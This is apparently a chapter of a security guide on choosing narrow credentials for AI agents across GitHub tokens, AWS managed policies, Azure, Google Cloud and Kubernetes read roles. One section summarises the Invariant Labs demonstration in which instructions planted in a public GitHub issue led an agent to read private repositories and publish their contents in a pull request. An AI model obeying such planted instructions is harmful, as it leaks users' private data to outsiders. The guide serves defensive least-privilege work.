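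This history includes passwords and keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software that finds such secrets, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

The rate in private repositories matters more to an approver. Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a summary of the same research, reports that 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret written into the code, against 5.6% of public ones. A plausible reason is that developers are less careful when they think only colleagues will see the code. The organisations GitGuardian scans may not be typical, so the 32.2% is a rough guide at best.

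GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% were still valid in January 2026. The owner of a leaked key therefore has to cancel it at the service that issued it. Until then, anyone who can read the repository's history may be able to use the key.

No GitHub permission limits a token to the current files, to one folder or to commits after a certain date. A developer who wants to hide the commit history from an agent can give it a copy of the current files and no token.

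### A bug fix in one repository out of 200

Suppose a company has 200 private repositories on GitHub, and a developer there wants an agent to find the cause of a bug in one of them, called checkout. The company and the numbers are invented. The developer can open all 200 repositories and has 5 private ones of her own. The agent needs to read the code, the bug report and the log of the failed build, and she will write the fix herself. The task therefore involves

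$$\frac{1}{200} = 0.5\%$$

of the company's repositories. If GitGuardian's rate for internal repositories holds at this company, about $200 \times 0.322 \approx 64$ of them contain at least one secret.

| Credential | Private repositories it can read | Can it change code? | Company repositories with a secret in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with repo | 205 | Yes, wherever she can | About 64 |
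| Fine-grained token, all company repositories | 200 | No | About 64 |
| Fine-grained token, checkout only | 1 | No | A one-in-three chance of 1 |
| Installation token, app on all repositories | 200 | No | About 64 |
| Installation token, app on checkout only | 1 | No | A one-in-three chance of 1 |

The last four rows assume read access to Contents, Issues and Actions only. A fine-grained token for all company repositories exposes as many of the company's secrets as the classic token does, but a security review might well pass it because it grants no write access.

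The company can make the narrow choice easier. GitHub lets an administrator send developers a link that fills in the token form in advance, with settings such as these:

```
target_name=acme
contents=read
issues=read
actions=read
expires_in=7
```

The link sets the token's owner, permissions and seven-day lifetime. It cannot set the repositories, so the developer must still select the checkout repository by hand, which reduces the token's reach from 200 repositories to 1.

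If the bug comes from a shared library in another repository, the agent's request will fail, and she can add that repository in a few minutes. If she also wants the agent to submit the fix, it needs write access to Contents and Pull requests, but still only in the checkout repository. As with Google's drive.file scope, a company that mainly fears leaks is probably safer with this token than with read-only access to all 200 repositories.

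### The Invariant Labs finding

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated what can happen when one token covers both public and private repositories. The company tested an agent connected to GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The test account had several private repositories and a public one where anyone could open an issue.

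The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. One of them contained instructions that an outsider could have planted. The agent followed them, read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could see it. The pull request included the user's salary and plans to move to South America, though these were demonstration repositories and nobody lost real data. The application by default asks the user to confirm each step, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

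heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the demonstration used no bug in the server, and that the agent could see private data because the server acts through the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. It recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need and using its own product, which can limit each session to one repository.

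flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, a scornful reply, argues that there was no vulnerability, only a badly chosen token, and that a fine-grained token for the necessary repositories removes the problem. This is right about the demonstration. The user's request concerned only the public repository, and a token limited to it would have kept the private ones closed. But some tasks need a public and a private repository together, for example when a company publishes part of its product as open source. The narrowest token for such a task covers both, and the agent could then leak from one to the other. Invariant Labs' rule would block the leak, but it would block the task too.

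A token without write access would also have prevented the pull request, but not a leak through some other tool.

### GitHub's protections and advice

GitHub has since added several protections to the server. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a scan for secrets in the data that agents exchange with public repositories. The scan can stop an agent from publishing a key, but it looks for credentials, so it would probably miss a salary or a moving plan.

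In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes hidden text such as invisible characters from issues and pull requests, but not instructions written in plain sight. The same announcement, which doesn't mention Invariant Labs, introduced an optional lockdown mode, in which the server withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories unless their author is allowed to change the code there. Lockdown mode would very likely have stopped the demonstration. It also prevents an agent from reading bug reports from the public, which is often what a maintainer wants an agent for.

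In the server's current documentation, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the necessary permissions and to use separate tokens for different projects. Using separate tokens directly addresses the cause of the leak. The advice on permissions is weaker than it sounds, because the list of minimum scopes beneath it starts with `repo`, which gives write access to every repository the user can change. A reader who follows the list exactly will create the broad classic token that GitHub advises against elsewhere.

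The server also has a read-only mode, which offers the agent only tools that read but doesn't change the token's permissions. If the agent can run commands on the developer's computer and finds a classic token in a settings file, it can use that token without the server to change code. Read-only mode is therefore a useful addition to a read-only, fine-grained token, but it can't replace one.

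## Assessing AWS ReadOnlyAccess against ViewOnlyAccess

An agent that looks after a company's cloud account often has to see dozens of services, and writing a policy for all of them takes time. AWS therefore offers managed policies, which are ready-made permission lists that it writes and updates. The usual choices for read access are ReadOnlyAccess, ViewOnlyAccess and SecurityAudit. ReadOnlyAccess lets an agent read the company's files and many of its database rows, while the other two are meant for looking at what exists and how it is set up. Even with either of those two, an agent can probably see a password that a developer has left in a program's settings.

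### What ReadOnlyAccess contains

AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* prints the whole policy. Version 185, of 18 May 2026, has well over a thousand entries. Each one names a service and either a single operation or, with a star, every operation that begins with the same letters. A much shortened version looks like this:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": [
  "dynamodb:Scan",
  "lambda:Get*",
  "s3:Get*",
  "secretsmanager:List*"
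],
"Resource": "*"
```

The star in the last line stands for every resource in the account. Unlike the invoice policy, this policy isn't limited to one bucket and prefix, so it also covers any bucket created later.

Many entries return only metadata. With s3:List* an agent can see the names and sizes of files, and with logs:Describe* it can see which logs exist. Others return configuration, such as ec2:Describe* for the settings of servers and iam:Get* for who has which permissions. A wildcard can also cover several kinds of data. For example, lambda:Get* returns a function's settings and also a link for downloading its code. (Lambda is Amazon's service for running small programs, called functions, on demand.)

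The entries that return content cover a wide range of data:

| Entry | What an agent can read with it |
|---|---|
| s3:Get* | Files in S3 |
| dynamodb:Scan | Every row of a DynamoDB table |
| cassandra:Select | Rows in Keyspaces, another of Amazon's databases |
| healthlake:ReadResource | Patient records in HealthLake, a store for medical data |
| logs:FilterLogEvents | The lines that programs write to their logs |
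| codecommit:GitPull | Source code, with its history |
| ssm:Get* | Settings and passwords in Parameter Store |
| sqs:Receive* | Messages waiting in a queue |

The policy also covers content in places an approver might not think to look, such as the company's correspondence with AWS support staff, its invoices and its tax registration documents. An agent with athena:Get* can read the results of other people's database queries, but it cannot start its own queries in Athena.

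AWS warns in its guide to these policies that a user with ReadOnlyAccess can read data "in storage services like Amazon S3 buckets and Amazon DynamoDB tables". The user can also read logs, which is probably more surprising, because programs often write customers' names, email addresses and whole error messages into them. A company with no buckets or DynamoDB tables can therefore still expose sensitive data by granting this policy.

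The policy also gives different levels of access to similar services. An agent can read rows in DynamoDB and Keyspaces, but for Timestream, Amazon's database for measurements over time, the policy allows only listing and describing. It doesn't cover querying the relational databases in Amazon RDS, which require their own login, but it does let an agent download their log files, which may contain parts of the data. An approver therefore has to look up each service the company uses.

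### Files, secrets, parameters and queues

The entries for S3, Secrets Manager, Systems Manager and SQS come near the end of the policy and matter a good deal.

For S3, ReadOnlyAccess allows s3:Get* and s3:List* without any condition. s3:Get* includes s3:GetObjectVersion, which fetches earlier versions of a file. If a bucket has versioning enabled, an agent can therefore read a file that someone deleted last year.

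Secrets Manager is Amazon's store for passwords and keys. The policy allows secretsmanager:Describe*, secretsmanager:List* and GetResourcePolicy. It does not include GetSecretValue, the operation that returns the secret. An agent can learn that a secret called prod/payments exists and when somebody last changed it, but needs a separate permission to read the value.

Parameter Store, a part of Systems Manager, holds settings that programs look up when they run. Developers also keep passwords there, and ReadOnlyAccess allows ssm:Get*, which lets an agent read the values. An agent may therefore be able to read a database password in Parameter Store that it couldn't read in Secrets Manager. AWS presumably regards Parameter Store as a place for settings and Secrets Manager as the place for secrets, but developers don't always make that distinction.

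SQS is a queueing service where one program leaves messages for another to process. ReadOnlyAccess allows sqs:Receive*. Receiving a message doesn't delete it, but does hide it from other programs for a while (30 seconds by default). If an agent reads an order from a queue, the program that ships orders can't receive it until that time is up. Many queues also set a message aside after a certain number of failed attempts to process it, and the agent's reads count towards that number.

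Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Missing Features* (2015) reports that a team at Campus Explorer used ReadOnlyAccess but denied a few of its operations, because they didn't think a read-only role should be able to pull messages off a queue. They were right, and version 185 of the policy still allows it more than ten years later.

### Read-only actions that start work

AWS says that ReadOnlyAccess excludes "mutating functions like create or delete". This is roughly true, but some of the entries make AWS do work, and a few have side effects:

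- logs:StartQuery runs a search over logs, and AWS charges by the amount of data searched. The policy also includes logs:StopQuery, with which an agent could cancel a colleague's search.
- polly:SynthesizeSpeech turns text into spoken audio, for which AWS charges by the character. The agent supplies the text, so this doesn't read anything in the account.
- comprehend:Detect* and rekognition:Detect* analyse text and images, again for a fee.
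- config:Deliver* makes AWS save a snapshot of the account's settings to a bucket that an administrator chose earlier.
- dms:Test* tests the connection to a database.

DynamoDB's Scan operation only reads data, but it reads the whole table and uses up read capacity. On a large table with fixed capacity, this could slow down the application that depends on the table.

None of this lets an agent destroy data, and for most companies the main risk is an unexpected bill. But ReadOnlyAccess doesn't guarantee that an agent "can't affect anything," even if an approver has promised colleagues that. A few "Get" entries also return temporary credentials, which pose a more serious risk depending on what they allow.

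The verb in an operation's name can also wrongly suggest a write. The policy allows s3express:CreateSession because a program must open a session before it can read from one type of S3 bucket. AWS added a condition that restricts the session to read-only mode.

### Wildcards and AWS's own updates

The permissions of a role with ReadOnlyAccess can grow in two ways without anyone at the company approving it.

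Wildcards are the first way a policy can grant new permissions without a change to its text. AWS checks the name of the requested operation against the policy at the time of each request. If AWS added a Lambda operation called, say, GetFunctionHistory, every role with lambda:Get* could use it the day it appeared.

Wildcards also explain some of the difference between the two password stores. If AWS had written secretsmanager:Get* instead of naming GetResourcePolicy, the policy would have let its holders read every secret in the account. The policy also lists by name dozens of operations for Glue, AWS's data-processing service, and leaves out GetConnection, which can return a database password.

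The second is through new versions of the policy. AWS says that an update to an AWS managed policy affects every user, group and role that has the policy. It says it is most likely to update one when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one. Customers cannot edit these policies.

Such updates are frequent. AWS created ReadOnlyAccess on 6 February 2015 and had reached version 185 by 18 May 2026, which is 184 updates in 4,119 days:

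$$\frac{4{,}119}{184} \approx 22 \text{ days per update}$$

By 21 July 2026, nine weeks later, AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* was at version 188. Its additions include 14 operations for Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. Two of these, GetHarness and GetConfigurationBundle, return agents' settings, judging by their names. A company that approved ReadOnlyAccess for its agent in May had therefore given it access to these settings by late July, probably without noticing.

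Most updates add permissions for services that a particular company doesn't use, so they often have no practical effect. They matter more for a company that adopts new AWS services quickly, because the agent may be able to read data in a new service from the start.

If an administrator attaches a copy of the policy instead, AWS won't update the copy, but its wildcards will still cover new operations. To keep the agent's permissions from changing at all, the administrator has to replace each wildcard with the names of the operations the agent needs.

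AWS keeps every past version of the managed policy, so an auditor at a company that still uses it can compare the approved version with the one now in force. The console shows the last 25 versions, which cover about 18 months at the average rate of revision. Older versions are available through the command line.

### What ViewOnlyAccess and SecurityAudit are for

AWS recommends ViewOnlyAccess to customers who want a policy similar to ReadOnlyAccess but without access to stored data. According to AWS's guide, the holder can list resources and see basic metadata but "cannot read resource content". The same advice appears on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site.

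The guide also says ViewOnlyAccess grants List*, Describe*, Get*, View* and Lookup* access, almost the same verbs as ReadOnlyAccess. The policies differ in which operations AWS picked for each service, so an approver can't tell them apart by their verbs.

ViewOnlyAccess also covers far fewer services than ReadOnlyAccess. CloudQuery makes software that copies information about cloud accounts into a database, and a customer asked on its forum whether the software would work with ViewOnlyAccess. In an undated reply, a forum contributor counted 93 services in ViewOnlyAccess and 273 in ReadOnlyAccess. The contributor expected more permission errors with ViewOnlyAccess and recommended a policy tailored to the data the customer wanted to copy.

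*Services mentioned in AWS ReadOnlyAccess policy but not in ViewOnlyAccess* (hermanschaaf, 2024) lists Secrets Manager, Keyspaces and HealthLake, among others. In January 2024, an agent with only ViewOnlyAccess therefore could not even list the names of stored secrets. The document does not list S3, DynamoDB, Lambda or Systems Manager, so ViewOnlyAccess allowed at least one operation in each.

SecurityAudit is for people and programs that check whether an account meets security requirements. AWS's guide describes it as permission to view configuration data for many services and to review their logs. VMware, which asks customers to attach SecurityAudit for one of its products, describes it as access to "security configuration metadata". The log access is important for an approver to consider because a log may contain personal data, even if the auditor only wants to see who signed in.

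VMware's page also shows a vendor asking for more access than it needs. VMware tells customers to attach SecurityAudit, but lists only ec2:Describe* and autoscaling:Describe* as the "bare minimum" for the product to work. A customer could use a policy with only these two entries, though it should test this first.

Some vendors ask customers to grant other permissions alongside ViewOnlyAccess and SecurityAudit. OX Security's *AWS OX Integration Policy* has customers attach both policies and then paste in a list of further permissions, including apigateway:GET and autoscaling:Describe*. A customer who recognises the two policy names should still read the added list, because the vendor gets those permissions too.

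### Passwords in configuration

Developers often give a program its database password through an environment variable, a named value that the program reads when it starts. Lambda keeps environment variables in a function's settings, so anyone who can view the settings can normally read the password.

An agent can collect passwords without a "Get" permission. Lambda's ListFunctions operation returns each function's name and settings, including its environment variables, so an agent can collect the passwords stored in those variables for every function in a region with a few list requests.

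ReadOnlyAccess lets a user read Lambda environment variables through lambda:List*. ViewOnlyAccess very likely does too, since AWS describes it as granting list access and it covers Lambda. SecurityAudit likely does as well, because its purpose is to show configuration. AWS's promise that a ViewOnlyAccess user cannot read resource content may be correct in AWS's own terms, because an environment variable counts as configuration. But if a company stores its database password in one, that user can very likely read it.

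An agent may also find a password that a developer has removed from a Lambda function's current settings. Lambda keeps the settings of each published version unchanged, so an older version may still contain the password.

Other services have similar weak spots, and ReadOnlyAccess covers all of these:

| Entry in ReadOnlyAccess | Where a secret may be |
|---|---|
| lambda:List* | A function's environment variables |
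| ec2:Describe* | The script that a server runs when it first starts |
| ecs:Describe* | The environment variables of a container, a packaged program |
| codebuild:BatchGet* | The environment variables of a software build |
| cloudformation:Get* | The template from which a team sets up its resources |

VMware's two-entry minimum includes ec2:Describe*, so even that policy would expose a password in a startup script. The best remedy is to keep passwords out of settings. A function can store a secret's name in its settings and fetch the value from Secrets Manager when it runs, so an agent that reads the settings sees only the name.

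A narrower managed policy can still expose passwords. AWS also offers a read-only policy for Lambda, which leaves out nearly all other services but still allows lambda:Get* and lambda:List*. An agent with this policy couldn't access the company's buckets, but it could read every password in the functions' settings.

### When encryption stops a reader

AWS encrypts most stored data, but whether this stops an agent with read permission depends on who controls the key.

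Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) keeps encryption keys and decides who may use them. Customers can create their own keys there, called customer-managed keys. Suppose an agent requests a file that S3 has encrypted under such a key:

1. The agent sends S3 an ordinary request for the file.
2. S3 checks that the agent's role has permission to fetch it.
3. S3 asks KMS, on the agent's behalf, to decrypt the small key that protects this file.
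4. KMS checks whether the role may perform kms:Decrypt with the customer-managed key.
5. If it may not, the request fails and the agent gets nothing.

ReadOnlyAccess allows kms:Describe*, kms:Get* and kms:List*, but not kms:Decrypt. A role with only ReadOnlyAccess therefore cannot read an S3 file that requires kms:Decrypt, even though s3:Get* covers the file.

With the other common kinds of encryption, the agent can still read the file. By default, S3 manages the keys itself and decrypts the file for anyone with permission to fetch it. Customers can also choose an "AWS managed key", which is in KMS but comes with a rule that lets everyone in the account use it through S3, so the role doesn't need kms:Decrypt in its own policy. Both kinds protect the file if someone steals a disk from Amazon's data centre, but that isn't the risk people have in mind when they approve an agent.

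An agent with ssm:Get* can retrieve the decrypted value of a password stored in Parameter Store as a SecureString, an encrypted parameter, if it is encrypted with the AWS managed key. Parameter Store uses that key unless the developer chooses a customer-managed one, so a SecureString may be less safe from casual readers than its name suggests.

Similarly, anyone who can list Lambda functions can read their environment variables under the default encryption, but if the variables are encrypted with a customer-managed key, reading them also requires kms:Decrypt.

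Even a customer-managed key doesn't hide the names of files or parameters, and it may not stop an agent from reading encrypted data. The key's policy may let the agent's role decrypt directly, or the role may have a second policy that includes kms:Decrypt. Some services decrypt with their own permission instead of the reader's. CloudWatch Logs, Amazon's log service, normally does this, so an agent with logs:FilterLogEvents can read a log encrypted with a customer-managed key. If a program copies a row from an encrypted table into a log, the table's key doesn't protect the copy.

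If a company later switches an S3 bucket's default encryption to a customer-managed key, the change affects only new files. Existing files keep their old encryption until somebody rewrites them, so the agent can still read them.

### An invented account under the three policies

Suppose a company's AWS account contains a bucket of 3,000 contracts, a DynamoDB table of 50,000 customers, a Lambda function with a database password in its environment variables, a payment key in Secrets Manager, and a mail-service key stored as a SecureString in Parameter Store. All of them use AWS's default encryption. The company wants an agent to report each week which resources exist and whether anything is misconfigured.

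| What is stored | ReadOnlyAccess | ViewOnlyAccess | SecurityAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 contracts in the bucket | All readable | At most file names | At most file names and the bucket's settings |
| 50,000 customers in the table | All readable | At most the table's name and settings | At most the table's name and settings |
| Password in the function's settings | Readable | Very likely readable | Very likely readable |
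| Payment key in Secrets Manager | Name only | Probably not even the name | At most the name |
| Mail key in Parameter Store | Readable | At most the name | At most the name |

The entries for ViewOnlyAccess and SecurityAudit follow from AWS's policy descriptions and from how Lambda's list operation works. They are good enough for a first decision, but the company should test them before relying on them.

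The weekly report doesn't require any contracts or customer records, but ReadOnlyAccess would let the agent read all 3,000 contracts, all 50,000 records and two of the three credentials. Either of the other policies would let it do most or all of the job while exposing only one password. But that password may give access to another database with as many customers as the DynamoDB table. Moving it to Secrets Manager before connecting the agent is probably the most useful thing the company could do, whichever policy it chooses.

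If the company has to use ReadOnlyAccess, it can protect the contracts, the function's settings and the mail key with a customer-managed key that the agent's role cannot use. It also has to re-encrypt the existing contracts. A customer-managed key should protect the table too, since DynamoDB checks the reader's permission to use the key much as S3 does.

### Testing a role before the agent gets it

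An administrator can find out what a policy allows without waiting for the agent to try. The first command below prints a version of ViewOnlyAccess. The version number is a placeholder, and the console shows the current one. The second asks AWS whether a role, here called agent-report, may perform five telling operations:

```
aws iam get-policy-version \
  --policy-arn arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/job-function/ViewOnlyAccess \
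  --version-id v20

aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-report \
  --action-names s3:GetObject dynamodb:Scan lambda:ListFunctions \
    ssm:GetParameter secretsmanager:GetSecretValue
```

The second command shows whether the role's policies allow each operation. ReadOnlyAccess should allow the first four but not the last.

The simulation doesn't show whether the agent could decrypt what it fetches, because that also depends on the rules attached to the key. To find out, the administrator should sign in under the role and try to read a harmless test file and a test parameter. She should also list the functions and look for environment variables in the output. These checks take a few minutes and give much better evidence than the policy's name.

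### AWS's advice and its own operations agents

AWS says in its guide that its managed policies "don't grant least privilege permissions", and that the most secure approach is to write a custom policy with only the permissions a team needs. It describes an easier but less secure way to start, which is to attach a managed policy, use its Access Analyzer tool to observe which permissions the holder uses, and then generate a smaller policy.

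The easier route suits a human team better than an agent, because the agent holds the whole managed policy during the observation period, when its owners know least about how it behaves. If they take this route, starting from ViewOnlyAccess and adding what is missing is safer than starting from ReadOnlyAccess and removing what is unused, because a missing permission causes an error when the agent needs it and an unneeded one doesn't.

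For a well-defined task, a custom policy can be very short. An agent that checks whether every bucket has the right encryption needs only these two operations:

```
"Action": ["s3:ListAllMyBuckets", "s3:GetEncryptionConfiguration"]
```

Campus Explorer's method is to keep ReadOnlyAccess and deny certain operations. This also works, because in AWS a denial overrides any permission, but the administrator has to think of every dangerous operation, including those AWS adds in later updates. An agent denied only s3:GetObject and dynamodb:Scan could still read old file versions and fetch rows with dynamodb:Query.

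AWS also runs its own agents in customers' accounts. One of them, DevOps Agent, investigates outages and keeps a journal as it works. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* explains that aidevops:ListJournalRecords gives access to detailed logs of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the data sources it consulted, and aidevops:ListChats to past conversations. ReadOnlyAccess includes both permissions. If DevOps Agent quotes a customer's record while investigating a failed payment, another agent with ReadOnlyAccess may be able to read the quotation, even if a customer-managed key prevents that agent from reading the original table.

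These permissions are for people and programs that use the DevOps Agent. The role that the company gives the agent determines what the agent itself can read, and an approver should review that role's policies as they would for any other vendor's agent.

Agents can also reach AWS through Amazon's MCP servers. Despite its name, the AWS managed policy AWSMcpServiceActionsFullAccess only lets the holder use these servers. The agent needs separate permissions for whatever the servers do in other AWS services. An agent with only this policy therefore can't read the contracts in the invented account, but adding ReadOnlyAccess would let it do so.

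## Assessing reader roles in Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes

Like AWS's ReadOnlyAccess and ViewOnlyAccess, the ready-made read roles in Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes differ in whether they include stored data, despite their similar names. Azure's Reader role lets users see how a company has set up its storage but normally doesn't let them open the files. Google Cloud's Viewer role usually does let them open files, although the role's own list of permissions doesn't include fetching them. The Kubernetes view role doesn't let users read stored passwords, but it does let them read program logs, which sometimes contain passwords.

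### How Azure separates actions from data actions

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an administrator gives an agent access by assigning its identity a role over part of the company's cloud, such as a subscription (roughly an account), a resource group or a single resource. Azure's term for that part is the "scope", which is unrelated to an OAuth scope.

As Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions* explains, a role has separate lists for the two planes. Actions contains control-plane operations and DataActions contains data-plane operations. Two further lists subtract from them:

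$$\text{control plane} = \text{Actions} \setminus \text{NotActions}$$

$$\text{data plane} = \text{DataActions} \setminus \text{NotDataActions}$$

The permissions in the Reader role are very short:

```
"actions": ["*/read"],
"notActions": [],
"dataActions": [],
"notDataActions": []
```

The star in Azure's Reader role covers every type of resource, including types added later, as in AWS's policies. The role's list of data actions is empty, so an agent with Reader can find a storage account and look up its settings, but by default it can't read the files inside. Microsoft listed data actions separately so that existing roles with wildcards would not gain access to data.

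NotActions removes operations only from the role that contains it, so a second role can still grant them. An administrator who wants to block an operation regardless of what other roles allow needs a separate mechanism, a deny assignment.

### What the Reader role returns

Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) counts 9,618 operations under `*/read`. They return the company's databases and storage accounts, network settings, security alerts, key vault names and the list of who has access to what. Token Security, which sells software that secures the identities programs use, also found that `*/read` returns the source code and environment variables of some scripts and web applications, which can expose passwords, as Lambda's settings do. Azure protects some sensitive settings with a separate permission, so the company should test the services it uses.

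Reader roles can also expose logs. In Azure's Log Analytics Reader role, the permission to search logs is an ordinary action, not a data action. Azure therefore treats at least some log lines as control-plane information, and the plain Reader role very likely lets an agent read many of them too.

Some roles with narrower names also include everything in Reader. Token Security found `*/read` in ten roles meant for one service or job, including Log Analytics Reader, Monitoring Reader and Managed Applications Reader. App Compliance Automation Reader contains nothing else, so it is Reader under another name. If an administrator assigns Log Analytics Reader over a subscription so that an agent can search logs, the agent can also read the settings of every resource there. An approver can check for this by printing the role and looking for `*/read`:

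```
az role definition list --name "Log Analytics Reader"
```

### The Azure roles that read files and secrets

Azure stores files as blobs in containers. To read blobs, an agent needs a role such as Storage Blob Data Reader, which includes the data action for reading them. An administrator can assign the role on a single container.

Storage Blob Data Reader also lets its holder obtain a key for signing temporary links to files. An agent can use such a link to share a contract with somebody who has no Azure account.

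Azure Key Vault is meant for storing passwords and keys. Despite its name, the Key Vault Reader role gives access only to the metadata of vaults and secrets, according to Microsoft's definition, reproduced in Cirriustech's *VaultRecon*. An agent that needs the value of a secret should have the Key Vault Secrets User role. Key Vault Administrator would also work, but Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Security* describes it as allowing every data-plane operation on a vault, which includes changing and deleting secrets.

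These Key Vault roles have no effect on vaults that use the older permission model, where each vault has its own list of who may read it. An auditor has to check that list as well, because an agent without any Key Vault role may be on it.

The separation between planes restricts an administrator much less. Someone with the Owner role can't read a blob directly, but can retrieve the storage account's access keys and use them to read it. An agent with only the Reader role can't retrieve the keys.

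### A VPN key that read-only roles could fetch

Azure's design works only if Microsoft puts every operation in the right category. Token Security found one that Microsoft had misplaced, which let read-only users fetch the key to a company's virtual private network (VPN). By its account, the mistake came about like this:

1. Azure lets an identity with only read permission send GET requests, the usual type of web request for fetching something, but refuses its POST requests.
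2. Operations that return secrets, such as the one that lists a storage account's keys, therefore use POST, even though they change nothing.
3. The operation that returned the shared key of a VPN connection used GET.
4. Anyone with `*/read` could therefore fetch the key.

The key works as a password between two networks, such as a company's office network and its network in Azure. In its demonstration, Token Security used an identity with only the Log Analytics Reader role to fetch the key, then connected with it. Depending on the configuration, this may work only from the office's registered internet address, so an attacker might first need access to the office network.

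Token Security reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", fixed it and paid the researcher $7,500. Fetching the key now requires a permission that ends in "action" instead of "read", so `*/read` no longer covers it. Microsoft rated the ten over-broad roles as a low-severity problem and did not change their permissions, but it added a warning to their documentation. An agent with Log Analytics Reader can no longer get the VPN key in this way, but it can still read the settings of everything within its assigned scope.

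Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for General* now describes the Reader role's `*/read` permission as "Read control plane information for all Azure resources", where Microsoft previously used "Read resources of all types, except secrets". The new wording is more accurate, but an approver should notice that it no longer mentions an exception for secrets.

*Read-Only Is a Lie* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reports that a user with only Global Reader, a read role in Microsoft's Entra directory, could use a single GET request to obtain a working credential belonging to the software that connects a company's own user directory to Microsoft's cloud. There may well be other mistakes of this kind.

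### Google Cloud's Viewer role

Google Cloud groups resources into projects, and Viewer is the usual broad read role for a project. The role is older than Google's current permission system. Google Cloud describes it as covering read-only actions, "such as viewing (but not modifying) existing resources or data".

Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* lists permissions for the Viewer role to see a project's buckets and look up information about one type of access key, but none to fetch a file. Viewers get the rest of their access from entries that Google by default adds to each new bucket's own policy, which treat all the project's Viewers as a group. If the bucket has one policy for all its files, which Google calls uniform access, the group can list and fetch every file in it. In other buckets, the group can list the files, and the default rules for new files often let it read them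 too.

Google's analysis database, BigQuery, does something similar, according to Google Cloud's *Basic roles and permissions*, by giving Viewers read access to each new dataset.

An approver can therefore look up Viewer and reach the wrong conclusion. Google's current role reference, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage roles and permissions*, shows which roles include the permission to fetch a file. Viewer isn't one of them, but Gemini Cloud Assist Viewer, a role for Google's AI assistant, is. In a project with default settings, an agent with Viewer can still read the files. This command prints the policy of an invented bucket:

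```
gcloud storage buckets get-iam-policy gs://acme-contracts
```

If the output lists a member starting with `projectViewer:` with the role `roles/storage.legacyObjectReader`, every Viewer in that project can read the bucket's files. An administrator can remove the entry but should first check whether any colleagues depend on it.

The Viewer role doesn't grant permission to read the values in Secret Manager, Google's store for passwords and keys. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* lists that permission under Owner but not under Editor or Viewer. An agent that needs one password should have the Secret Manager Secret Accessor role on that secret only, because the same role on a project lets it read every secret in the project.

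### Reader, Browser and the storage roles

Google has since introduced a basic role called Reader, with the same general description as Viewer. Reader doesn't get the extra access that buckets give to Viewers, and the role reference doesn't list it among the roles that can fetch files. An agent with Reader should be unable to open files by default, so Reader is the better choice for a general overview. Administrators can also attach conditions to Reader, such as an end date, but not to Viewer. But Google's web console doesn't offer Reader, so they have to assign it with a command or through the API, and many will probably keep using Viewer as a result.

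The Browser role is far narrower and is unrelated to web browsing. Google Cloud's *Browser roles and permissions* lists six permissions, which let an agent look up projects, the folders and organisation above them, and each project's allow policy. They don't let the agent see any storage buckets. The role suits an agent that maintains a map of the company's projects. However, the allow policy shows who holds which role, so an attacker could use it to decide whose account to steal.

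Google also has viewer roles for single services. The three for storage have confusingly similar names:

- Storage Viewer lists buckets but can't list or fetch ordinary files.
- Storage Bucket Viewer lists buckets and shows their metadata, but not their access policies.
- Storage Object Viewer lists and fetches files but can't list buckets.

An agent that reads contracts from one bucket needs only the Storage Object Viewer role on that bucket, and somebody has to tell it the bucket's name. An administrator can grant the broader Viewer role only for a whole project.

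### The view role in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system for running programs in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Companies often divide a cluster into namespaces, for instance one per team. Each Kubernetes permission allows a verb, such as "get", "list" or "watch", on a type of object, such as pods (running containers) or Secrets (stored passwords and keys).

The default view role in Kubernetes lets its holder read most objects in a namespace but not Secrets. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that Secrets can contain the credentials of service accounts, the identities that programs use in the cluster. A user who reads those credentials can act as any service account in the namespace, which the document calls "a form of privilege escalation". If one of these accounts can delete programs, a user with read-only access that includes Secrets can delete them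 too.

Recent versions of Kubernetes usually give programs short-lived credentials instead of keeping permanent ones in Secrets, which reduces this danger. But Trend Micro warns that an attacker who reads Secrets may still gain access to outside systems whose passwords the company keeps there.

The view role still exposes a good deal:

- the logs of running programs, including any personal data or passwords that a program prints
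- ConfigMaps, the objects in which developers keep ordinary settings
- environment variables whose values a developer typed directly into a program's description

If a developer sets an environment variable from a Secret instead, an agent with the view role sees only the Secret's name, as with AWS Secrets Manager.

How much the agent can read also depends on whether the administrator assigns `view` for one namespace or for the whole cluster, which includes every team's logs. Extensions can add their own object types to the role, so installing one may widen an agent's access without a new approval.

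Some agents need one Secret in addition to view. The administrator can write a small role that names it:

```
resources: ["secrets"]
resourceNames: ["payments-key"]
verbs: ["get"]
```

She shouldn't add "list" for all Secrets on the assumption that it reveals only their names. In Kubernetes, listing Secrets returns their contents as well. The following command checks whether an invented service account called agent can do this in the namespace shop:

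```
kubectl auth can-i list secrets --namespace shop \
  --as system:serviceaccount:shop:agent
```

### The roles compared

In the table, "secrets" means the values in Key Vault, Secret Manager or Kubernetes Secrets. Passwords in settings or logs count as configuration or stored content.

| Role | Resource listings | Configuration | Stored content | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Reader | All resources within its reach | Yes | No files by default, but very likely some logs | No |
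| Azure Storage Blob Data Reader | Containers and files | Containers only | Files | No |
| Google Cloud Viewer | Most resources in the project | Yes | Usually files and BigQuery tables | No |
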